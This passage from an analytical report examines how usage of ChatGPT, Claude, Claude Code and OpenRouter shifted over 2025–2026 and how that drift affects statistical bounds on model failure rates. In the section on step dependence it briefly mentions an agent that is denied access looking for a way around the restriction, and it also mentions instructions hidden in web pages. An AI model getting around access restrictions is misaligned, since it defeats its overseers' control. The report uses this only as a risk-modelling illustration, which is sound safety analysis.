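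*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* may show the effect of including data from after that date. It covers 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian network addresses up to July 2025. "Self-expression" (chitchat, personal reflection and role play) stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024, then jumped to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. The researchers suggest that people were using ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes as they grew more familiar with it.

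The timing suggests that templated messages sent by a program may explain the rise. A classifier would probably label a playful game character answering a group chat as self-expression, and the analysis describes no step that removes templates. The chitchat conversations average 1.05 exchanges, which is very short for people who want to talk but normal for a program that sends one message at a time. Persian makes up 11% of these conversations and Yoruba 3%, far more than either language's share of Australia's population, so some of the addresses may not belong to people in Australia. This doesn't prove that the rise is artificial. Until someone counts the templates in the Australian conversations, the jump to 60% is weak evidence of a change in how Australians use ChatGPT.

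WildChat's scrambled network addresses also don't identify users reliably. A student who uses a phone on the bus and a laptop at home looks like two users, while a whole university may look like one. After removing addresses that seemed to be shared, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of less than 1.4 each. Karnam and colleagues found that only 837 of 2.6 million addresses would have met the standard they set for their donors. When a regular user's address changes, the data count that person as a newcomer, so any change in their habits looks like a difference between new and old users.

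The other public logs are no better for this purpose. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only April to August 2023, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that most of its users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. *ShareChat* (2025) cautions that its collection of shared conversations covers different dates for different assistants, so a difference between two assistants may be due to when the conversations took place.

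### Sampling newcomers and following existing users

A developer who only wants to renew a bound doesn't need to know why the traffic changed, because a random sample of today's requests reflects both new users and existing users' changed habits in the right proportions. Knowing the cause helps the developer predict the next change and notice it early.

Take the earlier example, in which a bound of 1 in 10,000 failed once hazardous questions exceeded 4.5% of traffic. Suppose existing users ask such questions 2% of the time and newcomers ask them 8% of the time. If newcomers send a share w of all requests, the hazardous share is

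0.02(1 − w) + 0.08w = 0.02 + 0.06w,

which passes 4.5% when w reaches about 42%. The developer doesn't have to wait for that. When newcomers send only 5% of requests, a separate sample from accounts opened in the past month already shows what they ask for, and the developer can work out how much growth the bound will survive. If growth stops, this source of drift stops with it.

There is no such warning when existing users change their habits. Requests from new accounts may stay the same while those from older accounts change, and this drift can continue after the number of users has levelled off. To detect it, the developer has to compare requests from a fixed set of accounts month after month. The set should keep accounts that fall silent, because people who leave may have wanted different things from those who stay, and dropping them could make their departure look like a change in users'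 habits.

This kind of tracking intrudes on people's privacy, because it means keeping linked records of what each person asked for over many months. Outsiders mostly can't do it, since the companies that run the chatbots own much of the data, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out. Outsiders can instead ask users to donate their histories, and Karnam and colleagues paid only $5 for each person's conversations. But a group of 300 is too small for studying rare risks. If 1 user in 1,000 starts using a chatbot in some dangerous new way, a random group of 300 will include no such user about 74% of the time.

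## Claude: from short chats to long agent sessions

Since February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how people use them. The series, called the Anthropic Economic Index, had reached its sixth edition by June 2026. The early editions cover which tasks people bring to Claude and how fully they delegate them. The fourth, in January 2026, added a split between work, coursework and personal use. The later editions increasingly deal with agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent may take a hundred actions after a single user request, and it can fail at any of them.

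People can chat with Claude on the Claude.ai website. Claude Code is an agent for programmers that reads and edits files and runs commands, and Cowork is a similar agent for general office work. Other companies' software sends requests to Claude through the application programming interface (API).

### Counting conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic gets its figures without letting its researchers read the conversations. It draws a random sample, and Claude answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user is working on. Software tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar open-ended answers. Claude writes a label for each group, and the software drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), researchers see only the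 labels and counts.

For the Index, Claude also matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025.

This method protects privacy but makes mistakes hard to find. When Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool in 2026, some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and nobody could open the conversations to see why. Groups built from open-ended answers are especially bad for measuring trends, because two runs on the same data divide it differently. A topic can seem to shrink just because Claude described it in two ways and the software split it into separate groups.

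The groups are also a poor way to count failures. The tool's instructions favour labels that clearly name harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is.

### When the measurement changes

Some of the apparent drift in the Index may come from changes in Anthropic's methods. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory that persists between chats, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But between the August and November samples, Anthropic changed the model that classifies the conversations from Claude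 Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose the true share of directive conversations was 35% both times. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of directive conversations, but also labels 10% of the others as directive, would give an estimate of 40%. A stricter one, with rates of 85% and 4%, would give 32%. These error rates are hypothetical, and Anthropic has found that changing the model usually has a modest effect, but both classifiers are plausible. Running both on the same week of stored conversations would show how much of the fall was real.

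The unit of counting can also create a trend. When a programmer asks for help with a bug on Claude.ai, the exchange counts as one conversation, but Claude Code splits the same work into many small API calls, and Anthropic's sample treats each call as a separate record, often with a different task label. Coding's share of API records can therefore grow much faster than the amount of coding people do. Counting each call separately is right for bounding failures per request, but it is a poor measure of what people want.

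In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, so a school holiday is less likely to distort the results. It also began to report chats and Cowork sessions together. A trend in the combined figures could therefore come from the growth of Cowork, even if the chats have not changed.

### What changed on Claude.ai

Anthropic (2026), in *Learning curves*, compared the November 2025 sample with one from a week in February 2026.

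| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | – | – | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | – | – | 19% | 12% |
| Work | – | – | 46% | about 46% |

Coursework's share fell partly because students in several countries were on holiday. When students leave, every other share rises, even if nobody else changes their habits. If the ratio of personal to work conversations had stayed at its November level, personal use would have risen to 38%. The other four percentage points need another explanation, and Anthropic cites a rise in sign-ups around February that brought in more casual users. People asked more about sport, home maintenance and which product to buy. Newcomers also changed Copilot's traffic, but the evidence that they changed Claude's is mostly the timing.

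Anthropic attributes part of the decline in the top ten tasks to programmers moving from Claude.ai to the API, particularly to Claude Code. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% on the API. The move is harder to see between November and February. The top ten tasks lost five points in those three months, but the share of computing and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai changed by only about one point. It was 35% in February, and for November *Economic primitives* gives 34% in one chapter and 36% in another, perhaps because the two chapters treat unclassifiable conversations differently.

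These changes would have weakened a failure-rate bound only slightly. Personal use grew by a factor of 1.2, so by Bishop and Povyakalo's rule a bound of 1 in 10,000 would have become at worst 1.2 in 10,000, provided failure rates within the three types of use stayed the same. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had also appeared in earlier samples, which is reassuring because categories that the test missed entirely weaken a bound most.

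API traffic changed more. The shares of automated sales and automated trading at least doubled in the same three months. Automated sales includes researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. In automated trading, software prompts Claude to monitor markets and propose investments. When a category's share doubles, the worst-case bound doubles too, and a trading mistake may cost someone money before anyone has read Claude's output.

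### Long-standing users

People who had signed up at least six months before the February sample were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for users who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. Long-standing users also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, as judged by Claude. This gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same task, and was about 4 points when it also adjusted for country, type of use and choice of model.

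Longer-term users may succeed more often because they have learned to use Claude better, or because less successful users have left. Anthropic compared different people in the same week, so the comparison left out those who had already given up. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 60% of the time, the other half succeed 80% of the time, and nobody improves. If three fifths of the less successful half leave within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining users succeed 74% of the time, four points more than the 70% for newcomers. Comparing conversations about the same task does not remove this problem, because the people who left may have brought the same tasks and had worse results.

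The figures also don't conflict with ChatGPT's, where cohorts shifted away from work use over time. Claude's early adopters may have begun by using it almost entirely for work, then shifted towards personal use, while still using it for work more than new users do. Only records that follow the same accounts over time could show whether this happened.

A higher success rate may be a safety concern, because a practised user who wants help breaking into a network may also get better results than a beginner.

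### How long agents run

According to Anthropic's June 2026 edition, most Claude usage a year earlier was conversational, but sessions increasingly consist of long agent tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. People ask for similar things in both settings.

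People delegate more decisions in Claude Code even when Anthropic compares only sessions that used its mid-sized Sonnet model. So Claude Code's far more frequent use of the larger Opus models doesn't fully explain the difference. The same model may write the same blog post under constant supervision in one product and with hardly any in another, but a table of tasks counts both sessions as "blog post". If people move from one product to the other, the failure rate for blog posts may change even though the task mix stays the same.

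Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious projects.

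From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, so a forecast that extrapolated the autumn's growth would have been wrong within weeks. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users give the agent less freedom. People were also returning from their holidays, perhaps switching from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reads the same chart as showing a rebound after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February.

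Minutes are a rough guide to risk, because a faster model takes more actions in the same time. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) counted actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average (sometimes over 100), which suggests roughly 40 actions per session. Each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice in the subject and about 12 when the user was an expert. These averages cover the whole period, so they do not show whether the number of actions was growing.

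Over those seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. A bad command on a live system may take a shop or a hospital offline, whereas a programmer can usually undo a bad edit to a file.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems. These users are unusual, though, because the data cover only people who joined after mid-September 2025, and anyone who had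 reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day.

This shift has gone further among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Individual sessions may not have become longer, since one person can run several agents at once. But the amount of agent work limits how much people can check. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

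### What length does to a bound

Suppose that each step an agent takes fails with probability p, whatever happens at the other steps. A session of T steps avoids failure only if every step does, which has probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The probability that the session fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ,

which is close to pT as long as pT is small. The table uses a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per step.

| Steps in the session | Chance of at least one failure |
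|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 40 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 in 100 |

The same arithmetic applies to any rare event. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its API appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread randomly, 27% of 40-step sessions would contain at least one.

Sessions vary in length, and the overall failure rate per session depends on the average length, not the median. If 99% of sessions have 10 steps and 1% have 300, the average is 12.9 steps. If the share of long sessions rises to 4%, the average rises to 21.6 and the failure rate per session goes up by two thirds, while the median stays at 10. A stable median, like the 45 seconds in Claude Code, is weak evidence that the risk is stable.

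But growth at the very top of the range may not change the average much either. If the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns each ran 20 minutes longer, the average turn would lengthen by only 1.2 seconds. Almost all the extra risk would fall on the few people running those turns.

Session length also affects how a developer should test. To support a claim that 300-step sessions fail at most once in 1,000, a developer using the rule of three needs 3,000 complete sessions without a failure, or 900,000 steps. Testing isolated steps takes just as many steps, because the failure rate per step would have to be below 1 in 300,000. Isolated steps are easier to set up, since the tester does not need a working copy of someone's files, email and software. But they support the claim about sessions only if the steps are independent, an assumption that testing complete sessions avoids.

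On the API, a model developer may not know T, because requests arrive separately and Anthropic has no reliable way to link them into sessions. If a customer made its agent run ten times as long, Anthropic might see only an increase in requests.

### Why the steps are not independent

The formula can overestimate the risk when failures are concentrated in a few sessions. Suppose the average failure rate per step is still 1 in 100,000, but all the failures occur in one session in 1,000, where a confusing instruction gives every step a 1% chance of going wrong. Such a session has a 95% chance of failing if it runs for 300 steps. Overall, only about 1 session in 1,000 fails, compared with the formula's 3 in 1,000, because most of the failures happen in sessions that have already failed.

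The formula can also underestimate failures if later steps are riskier than earlier ones. An agent builds on its own previous work, so a wrong assumption at step 20 can lead it to delete the wrong files at step 200. An agent that is denied access to something may also look for a way around the restriction. Suppose the failure rate per step is 1 in 100,000 for the first 50 steps and five times higher after that. A 300-step session would then have about a 13 in 1,000 chance of failing, more than four times what the formula predicts from the early steps. A developer who tests mainly short sessions would probably miss the higher rate.

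Anthropic's coding data offer some indirect evidence. Experts reached verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, compared with roughly 30% of all sessions. For novices, the rates were 4% and roughly 15%. Trouble during a session is thus associated with a worse final result, although a difficult task could cause both. Most troubled sessions still recovered at least partly, including 60% of those with novices. These figures cover failures to complete a task, and safety failures may behave differently.

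Whether recovery helps depends on the safety criterion. An agent that damages a customer database and then restores a backup passes if the criterion is that the database must be intact when the session ends, but fails if the criterion forbids the damaging command.

The number of steps can depend on what goes wrong. A failed test may prompt the agent to try again, which makes the session longer, while a worried user may end it early. If retries are common, difficult tasks will be overrepresented in long sessions, so a simple comparison of long and short sessions will exaggerate the danger of adding steps to an easy task.

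Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which lets the user correct a bad plan before the agent acts on it. On the API, though, people appear to be involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

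A developer can check which effect is stronger by running similar tasks at several lengths. Suppose 10-step sessions fail once in 10,000. If steps fail independently, 100-step sessions should fail once in 1,000. If they actually fail once in 200, the formula underestimates the failure rate for that agent, and the developer should not use it to set a bound for 1,000-step sessions.

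## OpenRouter: developer traffic after reasoning models and agents

Anthropic's API records cover only one company's models, but records from OpenRouter, a *model router*, cover models from many companies. A developer connects a program to OpenRouter once, pays it for all usage, and names one of more than 500 models in each request. Switching models can be as simple as changing that name, so a model's traffic can change quickly.

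*State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. A *token* is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than an English word, and suppliers charge by the token. Aubakirova and colleagues could not read the prompts, so they inferred what people asked for from subject labels on a small sample.

The labels are rough. They cover only customers who agreed to the analysis in return for a discount, and companies with confidential code were probably less willing to agree. Google's text classifier also read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which is about 1% of a 20,000-token coding request. An agent's requests include long, fixed instructions. If these come first, the label describes the agent program rather than the user's task, so a request to a coding agent for a wedding speech might be counted under programming.

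OpenRouter's customers also differ from the public. Most are developers, and English made up 83% of tokens in the 2025 study, while more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language. These differences weaken the argument in SaaStr's *agents just passed humans in token usage* that the data is a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from outside the United States.

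### Longer prompts and more programming

According to the study, programming rose from about 11% of tokens in "early 2025" to over 50% by November. The labels began in May 2025, so the 11% can't be from the first months of the year. If it is from May, programming's share more than quadrupled in about six months. OpenRouter added some of the detailed labels only in mid-2025, so the earliest readings are the least reliable.

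The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average reply from 150 to 400. The growth in prompt length is clear, but the exact rate is uncertain because the study's text describes the past year while a chart caption starts in early 2024. The study also reports an average of about 5,400 tokens for prompt and reply together in late 2025, which is less than its figure for prompts alone, perhaps because the two averages cover different periods.

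Programming caused most of this growth in prompt length, since prompts in other categories barely got longer. A long prompt usually includes code, documents or earlier conversation, and sometimes instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. A safety test of short questions would miss failures that depend on this material.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, handled almost no tokens in early 2025 and more than half by November. This change doesn't have to involve any drift, because a developer who moves a program from an older model to GPT-5 raises the reasoning share even if the program sends the same requests.

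The growth of tool use is better evidence of what people want models to do. In a talk summarised in TeamDay's *OpenRouter COO*, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said the share of calls ending in a tool request had risen from under 5% to well over 25%. On Anthropic's models, it grew fivefold in twelve months. More of the traffic could therefore fail through harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

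### The traffic of a single model

The overall totals can hide large changes in what one developer's models receive. Science made up more than half of the tokens sent to OpenAI's models earlier in 2025, and under 15% by late in the year. Everything else therefore grew from under 50% to over 85%, so at least one other category must have grown by a factor of 1.7 or more. (The science label is less alarming than it sounds. Across the platform, 80% of it was about machine learning and AI, so its decline tells us little about dangerous chemistry or biology.)

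Traffic to xAI's models changed more abruptly. For most of the period, programming often accounted for over 80% of their tokens. In late November, consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, and the shares of technology, role play and academic subjects grew. Aubakirova and colleagues think the offer brought in many people who weren't developers. A company usually knows about such an offer in advance, so it could test the model on typical consumer requests beforehand.

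A model's task mix can also change because of what competitors do. In May 2025, proprietary models handled about 70% of role-play tokens. By late in the year, their share had fallen to 42% as users moved to models with downloadable weights, which often have fewer content filters.

Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens grew from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that it rose from "a small fraction" in March 2026 to more than 50% later that year. The March figure doesn't fit well with the study's 30% unless the share fell sharply over the winter. Revenue per token fell by about 60% over the same months as Asplund's reported rise, which suggests that many customers were moving to cheaper models.

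### Who stays with an ageing model

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and counted how many came back in later months. For a few models, one early cohort stayed far longer than the cohorts after it. About 40% of users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. With GPT-4o mini, only the cohort from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. Other models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, never had a cohort that stayed in large numbers.

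The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They think the first model that can do a difficult job gets built into people's software and is then hard to replace. But later cohorts could also leave sooner because newer models are already available when they arrive, even if the older model suits them as well as it suited earlier users. The data end in November 2025, when few of the later Gemini 2.5 Pro users had reached a fifth month, so the comparison with them depends mostly on earlier months.

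Either way, as a model ages, its traffic comes increasingly from early users with settled uses. Suppose half of a new model's requests come from people trying it out and half from software that depends on it. If 10% of the trial requests and 70% of the software requests remain after five months, total traffic has fallen to 40% of its original level, and the software's share has risen from 50% to 87.5%. By Bishop and Povyakalo's rule, a bound from the launch month could have grown by a factor of 1.75 with no new users or new kinds of request.

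After that, the traffic may become steadier, because a program keeps sending similar requests until someone edits it. A bound renewed in the sixth month might stay valid longer than the original. But some DeepSeek users left and later came back, so a model's old task mix can partly return.

### Agents overtake people in 2026

OpenRouter sorts its API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, into agentic, human and mixed, using signals such as how often a key calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agentic keys first used more tokens than human keys on February 6, 2026, and used about seven times as many in the last week of September.

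*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans as of August 10. Agent use had grown 14-fold in six months and human use 2.8-fold. The article calls the token counts weekly totals, but they must be daily averages, because OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). A combined weekly total of 8.7 trillion would be only a small part of that.

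*Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agentic keys accounted for 76% of the 790 trillion tokens in October, up from 8% a year earlier. This 9.5-fold increase in share is far larger than any change in the ChatGPT or Copilot records.

Some of the increase may come from the labelling. OpenRouter hasn't published the weights of the seven signals it uses, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. It labels each key as a whole, once a month. If a company uses one key for both chat and agents, a small increase in its agent work could move all the key's tokens from "mixed" to "agentic". But relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 8% to 76%, particularly since the platform's total tokens grew nearly 25-fold between January and October.

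### OpenClaw and other large sources

The most abrupt change came in early 2026, when OpenRouter's total roughly doubled, from 6.4 trillion tokens a week in early January to 13 trillion by February 9. Press reports attributed most of the growth to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. If OpenClaw had supplied all of the growth, its share would have risen from almost nothing to half of all tokens in about five weeks. With traffic changing that fast, even a bound that a developer renewed every quarter could have expired between tests.

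The later figures cast some doubt on this explanation. Dividing the August figure by 14 gives about 0.5 trillion tokens a day for agentic keys in early February, or 3.6 trillion a week. Total weekly traffic had grown by 6.6 trillion tokens, so agentic keys could have accounted for only a little over half of the increase, even if they had started from zero. OpenClaw could still have caused most of the increase if many of its users had mixed keys, or if they reached OpenRouter through resellers, whose traffic the charts in *Cache is Crucial* exclude. Otherwise, something else was also growing quickly.

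The tool-use share also shows that one source can move the totals. It spiked in May 2025, largely because of a single account, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. An account doesn't have to be enormous to do this. Suppose 5% of tokens come from requests that use tools. If a new customer increases total tokens by a tenth, all from such requests, the share rises to almost 14%, then returns to 5% when the customer leaves.

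Hermes Agent, another agent program, used 1.5 trillion tokens in one week in 2026, nearly as many as the other 49 applications in the comparison combined. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* estimates that this is about 20% of agent traffic, but it divides a weekly figure by one that appears to be daily. If Hermes Agent's total really is weekly, its share is closer to 3%.

Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares, wᵢ. The inverse of that sum, 1/Σwᵢ², is the number of equally large sources that would be just as concentrated. If one program has half the traffic, this number can't exceed four, however many small programs share the other half. Half the prompts in a test sample drawn from such traffic would follow one program's instructions, even if the sample contained thousands. An update to that program could change all of those requests at once, so a developer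 should calculate the failure rate both with and without the largest source.

### Tokens, requests and users

Bishop and Povyakalo's rule uses shares of requests, but OpenRouter reports shares of tokens, so we can't use the rule to calculate a new bound on failures per request from agents' 9.5-fold growth. The two shares can differ greatly for agents, which resend their entire context at every step, including their instructions, the files they have read and the results of earlier actions.

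Suppose a session starts with c tokens of context and each step adds d more. The request at step k then contains c + (k − 1)d tokens, and a session of T steps uses

Tc + dT(T − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, a 20-step session uses 390,000 tokens and a 40-step session uses 1.18 million. The number of steps has doubled, but the number of tokens has tripled. If each step has the same small, independent chance of failing, the risk only doubles, so token counts exaggerate the growth in risk as sessions lengthen.

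Suppliers store the repeated text in a cache and charge much less for it. In September, cached text made up just under 90% of agentic tokens. For human keys, new prompt text still made up most tokens, and replies and reasoning made up another 12%, so at least 62% were uncached. If 87% of agentic tokens were cached, as in OpenRouter's own example, agents used between 0.9 and 1.5 times as many uncached tokens as human keys, compared with seven times as many tokens overall. Models generated more text for human keys than for agents, because replies and reasoning were only about 1% of agentic tokens. Agents still matter for safety, since a command that deletes a database may take only twenty tokens.

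Caching also makes it harder to tell how much customers respond to prices. Across the models in the 2025 study, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This compares different models, though, and a cheap model may be unpopular because it is bad. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) follows the whole platform from early January to mid-November, over which the average price fell by 83%. In the second quarter, its measure of price elasticity was 5.5, meaning use rose by about 5.5% for each 1% fall in price.

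Agents could produce this apparently extreme response to price without any price cuts, by raising the share of tokens that are cached. At the October list prices for Claude Sonnet 5, a million tokens that are 60% cached and 1% output cost about $1.00. If the cached share rises to 87%, they cost $0.51, so the average price almost halves while list prices stay the same. The growth in agents therefore probably caused some of the fall in average price, and the elasticity figure can't be used to predict how much traffic a model would gain from a cut in its list price.

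The cached share of agent tokens depends on whether it is averaged over requests or calculated over all tokens. *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains why two figures for this share were circulating in August. In the average agent request, nearly 70% of tokens were cached, but across all agent tokens the share was above 85%. Longer requests tend to have a larger cached share, and they count for more in the overall figure.

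Here is a hypothetical week with 1,000 users, 60,000 requests and 606 million tokens.

| Group | Requests per user | Tokens per request | Share of users | Share of requests | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people who chat | 20 | 1,000 | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 90 people who get coding help | 200 | 6,000 | 9% | 30% | 18% |
| 10 people who run agents | 2,400 | 20,000 | 1% | 40% | 79% |

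If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests from the first two groups and on 5 in 10,000 requests from agents, its overall failure rate is 2.6 in 10,000 requests. A developer who built the test set from token shares would estimate 4.2 in 10,000, and one who picked users at random and took one request from each would estimate 1.0. Sampling by user is the more dangerous mistake, because the developer would announce a bound that is too low.

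User counts are still useful for identifying who bears the risk. If failures are independent, about 70% of people who run agents would see at least one failure that week, compared with 0.2% of those who only chat.

Programming's share rose from 11% to 50%, but Aubakirova and colleagues call it a share of tokens in their text and a share of queries in a chart caption. The difference matters because programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones by late 2025. If the 50% refers to tokens, programming made up only 20% to 25% of requests. Assuming that programming prompts were always 3.5 times as long, a rise from 11% to 50% of tokens is a rise from about 3% to 22% of requests. A bound on failures per request could then have grown by a factor of 6.5, rather than the 4.5 calculated from token shares.

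## Image generation in ChatGPT: a new feature and the uses it brought

Developers also change the traffic their models receive when they add features. On March 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into the GPT-4o model. ChatGPT could already make pictures with an older system, DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator could make photorealistic images, put text in them reliably and transform pictures that users uploaded. Within days, many people were posting pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, on social media.

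### How much of the rise lasted

Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports from the study by Chatterji and colleagues that multimedia grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2024 to just over 7% a year later. The share spiked in April 2025, and the 7% was what remained three months later, after the craze had faded. Some of the growth since mid-2024 may have come before the image generation feature launched.

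Total traffic grew almost sixfold over about the same year, so the number of multimedia messages rose roughly twentyfold. According to Deming's newsletter, forklightning, tutoring accounts for 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day. That implies a total of about 2.5 billion messages a day, so multimedia's 7% share would be nearly 180 million.

OpenAI's multimedia category covers creating an image, analysing one, and making or finding other media, so not all multimedia messages are requests for images. OpenAI's examples include asking who is in a photo, writing slides for a conference and looking for a podcast. About 80% of multimedia messages ask ChatGPT to produce something, according to Deming, so image analysis can't be the main use.

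OpenAI released a second generator, Images 1.5, in December 2025 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026, according to PCMag's *OpenAI Boosts ChatGPT's Image Generator With Web Access, Multi-Image Support* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, multimedia made up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

The 7.8% is less than one percentage point above the study's figure for mid-2025, and the difference may not reflect a real increase, because Signals gives more weight to long conversations than the study did. People who make images often ask for one change after another. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* describes this back-and-forth as a notable feature of the new version.

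OpenAI links multimedia's 7.8% share for the quarter to Images 2.0, but also describes a consistent rise since the start of 2026, months before that release. The quarter includes 20 days before the launch. If the share was 7% on those days, it averaged about 8% for the rest of the quarter, a gain of one percentage point. A quarterly average can't show whether that gain lasted or was another short spike.

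### Attributing a change to a launch

The simplest way to estimate a launch's effect is to compare the actual result with the one the earlier trend would have produced. For example, Appfigures' *GPT-4o Reversed the Trend for OpenAI* (2024) estimates that monthly downloads of the ChatGPT app rose by 4.8 million, from 13.9 million in April 2024 to 18.7 million in May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. But downloads had fallen by 26% between November and April, or about 6% a month. If they had kept falling at that rate, May would have had 13.1 million, so the estimated effect of the launch is 5.6 million. Download counts don't show what the new users asked for.

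With a longer series, statisticians estimate the trend and the jump together:

yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ + error

Here yₜ is the share in month t, t₀ is the month of the launch, and Dₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the monthly trend before the launch, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The equation doesn't fit well when the share spikes and then settles, because a single straight line has to cover both the spike and the months after it. Without a separate term for the spike, the line will overstate how quickly the new use is disappearing.

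*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) applies a related method to posts from a Reddit forum. It uses the data to find when trends changed, compares the slopes before and after each change, and treats a change as stable only if it appears in at least 50 of 100 random resamples. Resampling guards against trends that depend on a few unusual posts, but it can't identify the cause of a change.

Only three full months, January to March 2026, separate the launches of Images 1.5 and Images 2.0 in ChatGPT, which is very little data for estimating a trend. There is also no normal April to compare with. The study's data begin in May 2024 and Signals begins in July 2024, so the only earlier April in either series is April 2025, the month of the Ghibli craze. Multimedia's share could therefore have fallen between April 2025 and April 2026 even if Images 2.0 was a success.

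A comparison group would help account for both the season and the news. Suppose multimedia rises from 3% to 8% of messages among subscribers who have a new feature, and from 3% to 4% among free users still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or four percentage points. This assumes that without the feature, both groups would have changed by the same amount. A craze makes that assumption less plausible, because free users see the pictures too and may try the old tool or pay for the new one.

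OpenAI's launches have made it hard to compare paying users who have a new feature with free users who don't. In spring 2025, free users got image generation within days of paying users. With Images 2.0, everyone got the basic version at the same time. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that only paying customers got "thinking mode", in which the model plans an image before drawing it. Comparing paying and free users could show the effect of thinking mode, but not of Images 2.0 as a whole.

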